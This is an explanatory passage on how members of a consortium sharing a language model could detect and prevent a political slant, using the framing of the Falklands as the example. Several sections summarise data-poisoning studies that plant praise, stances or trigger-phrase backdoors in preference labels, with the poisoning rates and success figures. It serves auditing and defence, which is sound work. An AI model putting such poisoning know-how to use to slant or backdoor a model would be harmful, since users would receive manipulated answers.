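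The consortium's members could likewise find a slant in their shared model without knowing its cause. Suppose they agree beforehand that a balanced model would open with the sovereignty dispute in about half of its answers about the islands. They then ask 1,000 varied questions, half with "Falklands" and half with "Malvinas", and the model opens with the dispute in 700 answers. That would be good evidence of a slant, but they would still have several possible causes to consider.

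| Possible cause | How it could favor Argentina's framing | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Original training text | Much of the text about the islands comes from Argentine sources | Base models trained on different text |
| Example answers | Their writers usually begin with the history of the claim | Versions before and after this stage |
| Human preference labels | Annotators, guidelines or reviewers favor the dispute | Copies trained on different labels |
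| AI feedback | The grading model or its rubric rewards mentions of the dispute | Copies trained with a different grader or rubric |
| Developer's later choices | A system prompt tells the model to mention territorial claims | The same model with and without the prompt |
| Test format | The questions themselves mention a dispute | The same model with reworded questions |

Members who can use only the finished chatbot could check the last row, and perhaps the system prompt. To check the other rows, they would need saved versions of the model or new training runs, like those in the controlled studies that change only the labels. *The New York Times* faced the same limit when it tested Grok from outside.

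Comparing versions of the model saved before and after preference training would narrow the search considerably. If the model opened with the dispute in 500 answers before that stage and 700 afterwards, the text and the example answers alone couldn't explain the change. But the labeling agency could still say that its annotators had chosen freely and that the other members had approved the guidelines. The members would have to examine the labels, including those that reviewers had changed or discarded.

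## Deliberate manipulation and the checks on a labeling supplier

Before examining the labels, the consortium's members would want to know how many bad ones it takes to change a model. Computer scientists study this by deliberately corrupting part of a training set, a technique called data poisoning, and measuring the effect on the model. Several of these experiments used preference labels, and some of those had political targets.

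### Experiments with corrupted labels

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model praise or criticize six targets, including refugees, Shell and Planned Parenthood. They added pairs of answers to two public preference datasets, enlarging one by 1% and the other by about 5%. In most of the new pairs, the preferred answer mentioned the target in the desired tone. They trained a reward model on the mixture and used it to train a chat model in three rounds. In each round, the chat model wrote 32 answers to every prompt and learned to imitate the one the reward model scored highest.

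In 80–95% of comparisons, the reward models scored the planted kind of answer above the one people had originally liked. Their accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the manipulation.

The manipulation worked in 18 of 24 cases. A case counted as a success if the share of the chat model's answers that mentioned the target in the desired tone grew and reached at least 10% by the end. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve attempts at praise, the target came up in at least 95% of answers, sometimes in reply to unrelated questions. Any tester would notice a chatbot that praises Shell when asked for a recipe, so manipulation this strong would defeat its purpose.

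Baumgärtner and colleagues also corrupted the example answers that the chat model learned from. They estimate that corrupting only the reward model's data would probably work only if the chat model already mentioned the target in more than about 5% of its answers. A supplier that wanted to favor one framing of the Falklands would probably meet this condition without corrupting the example answers, because both framings are common in ordinary text.

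A slant can also stay hidden until a prompt contains a particular phrase. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3% of the pairs in one dataset so that the preferred answer mentioned a target, such as Trump or immigration, whenever the prompt contained a trigger phrase. They trained 22 open models with DPO. When the phrase was present, Llama 2 7B mentioned Trump 96 percentage points more often than a copy trained on unaltered data, while the increase for Phi-2 was only 1 point. Without the phrase, most of the models behaved almost normally.

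Larger models were not reliably safer. Averaged over four targets, the increase in mentions was 31 points for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and 78 points for the 14-billion version, but it fell from 67 points for the smaller version of Llama 2 to 12 for the larger one. Fu and colleagues counted only mentions, though, and a model's output can mention immigration more often without favoring a side.

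*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a test that did target a stance. The altered pairs, 10% of the total, taught two models to express a negative view of AI whenever a prompt was about it. After DPO, both models did this more often on new prompts, even when the user hadn't asked for an opinion, though the learned preference carried over only partly. Both models still improved on a standard benchmark. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the Falklands case because the cue was a topic instead of a fixed phrase.

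Some developers also train on feedback from ordinary users, who can plant claims through it. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) altered 200 of 2,000 feedback items to reward false statements about an invented animal. In multiple-choice questions, the model then chose the false statement between 51% and 65% of the time, up from 5%. The same amount of altered feedback made no visible difference when the model answered in its own words. Even with 5,000 of 10,000 items altered, only 16% of those answers contained the false claim. The paper describes the results with direct preference optimization (DPO) as comparable, but reports a multiple-choice figure of only about 11% for that method.

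The number of altered items mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time after training on 100 altered items among 10,000 ordinary ones, up from 34% before. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary feedback did little to cancel the effect because it was mostly about other subjects. A rule that no member may supply more than a tenth of all labels would therefore give little protection if that tenth included most of the labels on the Falklands.

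All of these experiments used fairly small open models, and the researchers themselves acted as the attackers. The results are evidence of what corrupted labels can do, but they don't show whether any state or company has corrupted the labels in a shared project.

### When every label is sincere

A supplier can slant a model without false labels by choosing its annotators. In the worked example, raising member A's share of the pool from 20% to 60% raised the win rate of X, the answer that opens with the dispute, from 52% to 66%. X gains 140 labels out of 1,000, but nobody could identify 140 bad ones, because every label records an annotator's honest preference between two accurate answers.

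Methods for finding bad labels mostly look for carelessness. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimate how attentive a chatbot's users are by showing them one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Their formula is:

chance of choosing the stronger model = 50% + attentiveness × (expected rate − 50%)

Attentiveness runs from 0 to 1. If attentive people choose the stronger model 70% of the time, a user who chooses it 60% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5, and a developer might discard that user's labels. The formula has no term for political preference, so someone who reads both answers closely but often prefers how the weaker model describes a border would get a low score, like someone who clicks at random. A partisan whose favorite framing came mostly from the stronger model would get an especially high score.

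Fact-checking the answers wouldn't help much either. One dataset that Graham and colleagues used contained 50 pieces of marketing copy and advice about dietary supplements. Research supported every claim, but the text emphasized the claims that helped to sell the product. After training on it, GPT-4.1 pushed back less against dangerous delusions, and its average score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. The model learned from example answers, so the result may not carry over to preference labels.

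To find a selected pool, the members have to compare how often it preferred X with how often other people would have, given the same choices.

### Giving several pools the same items

The most direct check is for several members to recruit their own annotators and have them label the same kinds of pairs as the supplier's annotators, under the same guidelines. A computer assigns the pairs at random so that no pool gets easier or more one-sided pairs. The test pairs should look like ordinary work, since an agency that recognized them could give them to its most balanced annotators.

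Suppose the supplier's annotators prefer X 66% of the time and the comparison pool does so 52% of the time. The number of labels needed from each pool to detect this difference is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the pools don't differ, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The result is 7.84 × (0.224 + 0.250) / 0.14², or about 190 labels per pool.

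The formula assumes that the labels are independent, which they aren't if one person gives many of them. Someone who prefers X on one pair will probably prefer similar answers on others. If each person gives m labels, and two labels from the same person have correlation ρ, the members have to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The table assumes a correlation of 0.1.

| Test | Labels per pool | Annotators per pool |
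|---|---|---|
| One topic, one label per person | 190 | 190 |
| One topic, 20 labels per person | 550 | 28 |
| One topic, 50 labels per person | 1,120 | 23 |
| 20 topics, one label per person on each | 7,200 | 360 |

The last row uses a stricter threshold. If the members tested 20 unrelated topics at the usual 5% level, they would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the pools didn't differ on any of them. Dividing the 5% by 20 keeps the overall risk at about 5% but raises the number of labels needed on each topic to 360.

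Smaller shifts take many more labels to detect. A difference of five percentage points requires roughly 1,600 independent labels per pool, as in the experiment outlined earlier. But with β at 0.1, a rise in X's win rate from 52% to 57% would raise the share of the model's answers that open with the dispute from 69% to 94%. Finding no shift in 190 labels therefore doesn't rule out one large enough to matter.

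This check detects differences in who the annotators are, but it misses a slanted guideline that every pool follows, because even very different pools give nearly the same labels when a rule is clear. To test the guideline, the members could give half of each pool a different version, which would roughly double the cost.

A difference between the pools doesn't prove that the agency manipulated the labels deliberately, because it may simply have hired people who live nearby. It also doesn't show which pool is right, since the comparison pool might be the unusual one. A third pool from a country with no stake in the dispute would give another reference point but not a neutral standard.

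Working conditions could also make labels differ. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a framework for auditing labels from annotators under stress. They suggest that long exposure to distressing material could change which answers annotators prefer. If many annotators work under the same conditions, their labels could shift in the same direction. Averaging wouldn't remove that shift, and high agreement between annotators wouldn't rule it out.

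Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but have no results yet. If they are right, a difference between an exhausted pool of annotators and a rested one could be mistaken for a national difference. The members would need to compare the annotators' workloads, breaks and previous tasks as well as their nationalities.

### Records of labels and returned work

Comparing pools reveals a difference but not the step that caused it. To identify that step, the members need the records described earlier, which link each label to its annotator, reviewer and guideline version. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the datasets available for analysis don't reliably identify the annotator, and logs of who was assigned each task are often missing.

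Biased review is often easier to detect than a biased pool. Suppose annotators give 1,000 labels on territorial questions, 520 for answer X and 480 for answer Y, which opens with British status. Reviewers send back 5% of the labels for X and 30% of those for Y. About 40 labels on each side would usually be enough to detect a difference this large, and the review log contains more than ten times as many. The log has to list returned work by topic, because an average over all subjects could hide the pattern.

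The higher return rate might be fair, for example if the annotators who chose Y worked faster and made more mistakes. Reviewers from other members could recheck the 170 returned labels and a sample of accepted ones without knowing the original decisions. If they would return similar shares of the previously returned and accepted labels, the agency would have to explain the higher return rate.

The log is less useful once annotators have learned which answer passes. They then choose X the first time and the reviewers have little to send back, so the log could show the fewest returned answers where the pressure has been strongest. The members could look for this pressure by tracking each annotator's choices over time. If an annotator chose X 40% of the time in the first week and 80% in the sixth, and annotators elsewhere haven't changed, the agency's feedback is one of the first things to examine.

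Storing these records is cheap, but a supplier that keeps its own logs can also edit them. It would be safer for annotators to work in software that another member runs, much as Sama's staff worked in Meta's. The log would still not include a supervisor's spoken advice.

### Dividing the work among members

The members could also prevent some problems by splitting the work among themselves. Several could recruit annotators, all could approve the guidelines, and people from different members could settle disagreements. Unlike the separation of roles in the Chinese standard, this would prevent any single government from employing everyone who handles a label.

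Assigning disputed pairs to arbitrators at random can offset partisan rulings. In the earlier example, an arbitrator who always ruled for X raised X's win rate from 52% to 77%. If a random half of the disputed pairs went to that arbitrator and the other half to one who always ruled for Y, X would win 52% again. But the rulings would contradict each other, which would add noise to the labels.

Having different members write the example answers and label the preferences would also help. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among answers from a manipulated chat model, it picked few of the planted answers until those made up most of the choices. They recommend a trusted source for the reward model's data, or at least different sources for the two stages. Splitting the work takes time and coordination, and it fails if the members share the same view of the Falklands.

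Guidelines in several languages need their own check. Having an outsider translate them back into English, as suggested earlier, is cheap and would expose a rule that changed in translation. But a competent translator would turn "Malvinas" into "Falklands", hiding one of the most politically loaded choices in the text. A glossary of contested terms would solve that problem.

Connotations are harder to compare, because a word that sounds neutral in English may suggest an illegal occupation in Spanish, and the translation back may lose the difference. The members could have bilingual annotators label the same pairs, with half the annotators using each version. That would measure the effect of the translation directly, but by the formula above, finding even a large effect would take hundreds of labels.

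### Reweighting and cross-camp approval

If the members know where the annotators come from, they can correct an unbalanced pool without hiring more annotators. Suppose 60% of the labels come from A and the members had agreed on 20%. They can count each label from A as one third of a label and every other label as two. X's win rate then falls from 66% to 52%.

The correction makes the data less precise because the larger weights go to fewer people, so 1,000 weighted labels carry about as much information as 600 unweighted ones. The correction also depends on the annotators from outside A being typical of their countries. If the agency hired only Britons who sympathize with Argentina, doubling their weight would make the problem worse.

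Choosing the target of 20% is also a political decision. Equal shares for each member, shares by population and shares by number of users could produce three different models. Falkland Islanders, the people most affected, might hardly count under any of these methods because there are only a few thousand of them.

Another approach is to favor answers that both camps accept. Community Notes, the fact-checking feature on X, similarly displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. The consortium could ask annotators whether each answer is acceptable, then require a majority in each camp to say yes. The shares below are invented.

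| Answer | Annotators from A who accept it | Others who accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with the dispute | 80% | 45% |
| Opens with British status | 35% | 75% |
| Gives both in the first sentence | 60% | 65% |

Only the third answer passes, although neither group likes it best. Adding annotators from A wouldn't change the result if opinions within each group stayed the same, so the supplier would gain less from its choice of nationalities. It could still choose unrepresentative people within each group.

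The rule works only if someone has written an answer that both sides can accept. Otherwise, the members would have to drop the pair. The rule also gives each side a veto, even over facts. If most annotators on one side rejected any mention of the 2013 vote, the model would learn to leave it out. To prevent this, the members would need a separate list of facts that neither side can veto.

### Software that describes what labels teach

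All of these checks require someone to suspect a slant on a particular topic first. A dataset with hundreds of thousands of pairs may contain slants that nobody thought to look for, and researchers are developing tools that describe what such a dataset rewards.

Some tools turn labels into written rules. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) presents a method that reverses Anthropic's use of a constitution. It generates principles that would explain a set of labels, then uses a model as annotator to test how well they explain them. If the list included "prefer the answer that begins with the history of a claim", the members could discuss that rule, but they still wouldn't know whether the preference came from the annotators, the guidelines or the reviewers.

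Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, ask a language model for possible reasons to choose each option, then condense the reasons into a few named scales. They describe a related approach by Movva and colleagues (2025) as bottom-up, since it finds features in data that people have already judged and then labels those features in words. For chatbot answers, 15 of the named scales captured only about 6% of the variation between answers, compared with 14–17% for films, wines and moral dilemmas. A readable summary of preference labels may therefore omit most of the differences between answers.

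The same method can be used to ask annotators for their reasons. After each choice, the software displays its guesses about what the person liked, and the person can confirm or change them. In two experiments with about 450 people each, one on moral dilemmas and one on films, these corrections helped predict later choices. In the consortium, they could show whether an annotator chose an answer for its politics or for its shorter sentences, although an annotator who knew the purpose could always give the innocent reason.

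In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could predict from preference data how training on it would change a model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which match recognizable concepts. They looked for groups of features that were more active in chosen answers than in rejected ones, and predicted that training would strengthen them. Then they trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on Dolci, a public preference dataset, and measured the changes.

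The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in the changes for features across the whole dataset, but only 58% for effects limited to certain kinds of prompt. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that many of these kinds of prompt were too rare to change the model much, since they often made up only about 0.1% of the data. The predictions also exposed pairs in Dolci that reward compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe.

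Questions about the Falklands would probably be at least that rare. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, 0.1% is 100 pairs, too few even for the simple comparison of 66% with 52%. The tool may also lack a feature that represents which fact comes first. It is more likely to find a broad habit, such as favoring whichever government controls a territory, than a slant about one group of islands.

Bhalla and colleagues can also reduce the effect of an unwanted feature. One method subtracts a multiple of the feature's score from the reward:

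new reward = old reward − λ × feature score

In one test, researchers planted traits such as overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins in 5% of the training prompts. This correction and similar ones mostly reduced those traits. In the Falklands example, suppose X scores 1 on "opens with the dispute" and Y scores 0. In the pool with 60% of annotators from A, the reward gap is 0.66. Setting λ, the strength of the correction, to 0.66 removes the gap. Setting it to 0.58 leaves the gap of 0.08 that the 20% pool would have produced, so whoever sets λ has more control over the answer than any annotator.

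### Replacing the annotators

The consortium could avoid a national labeling workforce by using a model to make the comparisons. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' ratings match those of some groups of people more closely than others. Three models rated comments and emails for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, using three prompts for each dataset. The researchers compared these ratings with those from people of known gender, race and education.

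The estimated chance that a model agreed with someone from a given group was always between 46% and 55%. The models agreed more with white annotators about offensiveness, but more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. The choice of model, the wording of the prompt and the amount of human disagreement about a text predicted agreement much better than demographics did. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representation of particular groups isn't a substantial concern.

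The study didn't test nationality or political views, so it is weak evidence about the Falklands. Its finding about prompts fits the earlier point that one line in a shared grading instruction can affect every score. In that case, the person to watch is whoever writes the principles rather than the recruiter.

AI feedback still makes some checks easier. Comparing the effects of two versions of a principle takes only hours, and the grader doesn't get tired or remember the first round. But rewriting the principles can't remove leanings the grader picked up in its own training. If one member supplies the grading model, that member becomes the consortium's new labeling supplier. It would still be useful to compare the model's judgments on a sample of pairs with those of people from several countries.

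Taking labels from the chatbot's users would also remove the agency. But Cai and Li point out that gold questions and repeated items don't suit this kind of data, because a platform can't choose its users' questions or make them answer twice. The results from Hillel and colleagues suggest that a coordinated group of users could exploit the lack of these checks.

### Disclosure rules and annotators' privacy

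The members would have to write most of these checks into their own contract, because public disclosure rules require much less. The European Union's AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to document where their training data came from, how they selected it and how they checked it for biases. Regulators get this documentation on request, but the public gets only a summary of the training content. The Act's documentation rules mention labeling procedures for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, but not for general-purpose models.

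California's training data law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their datasets that includes the types of labels. A developer could arguably meet the label requirement with a phrase like "pairwise preferences". The federal purchasing guidance described earlier covers only models that agencies buy. None of these rules specifically requires a developer to publish its annotators' nationalities, its labeling guidelines or the share of labels that reviewers overturned.

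Fuller disclosure could harm the annotators. A log that connects a name to hundreds of choices about sovereignty also records that person's political opinions, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. An annotator who works for a state that claims the Falklands, and who often prefers answers that open with the islands' British status, could lose the job or worse. Annotators who fear this may choose the answer that matches the state's official position, so the log could create the slant it is meant to detect.

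An outside auditor could keep the names and give the members only code numbers and group results. Removing names isn't always enough, because colleagues could identify the only Chilean in a team of 40. The auditor could refuse to report on any group smaller than, say, 20 people. That would protect the Chilean annotator, but it would also hide how a handful of Falkland Islanders had judged answers about the Falklands.
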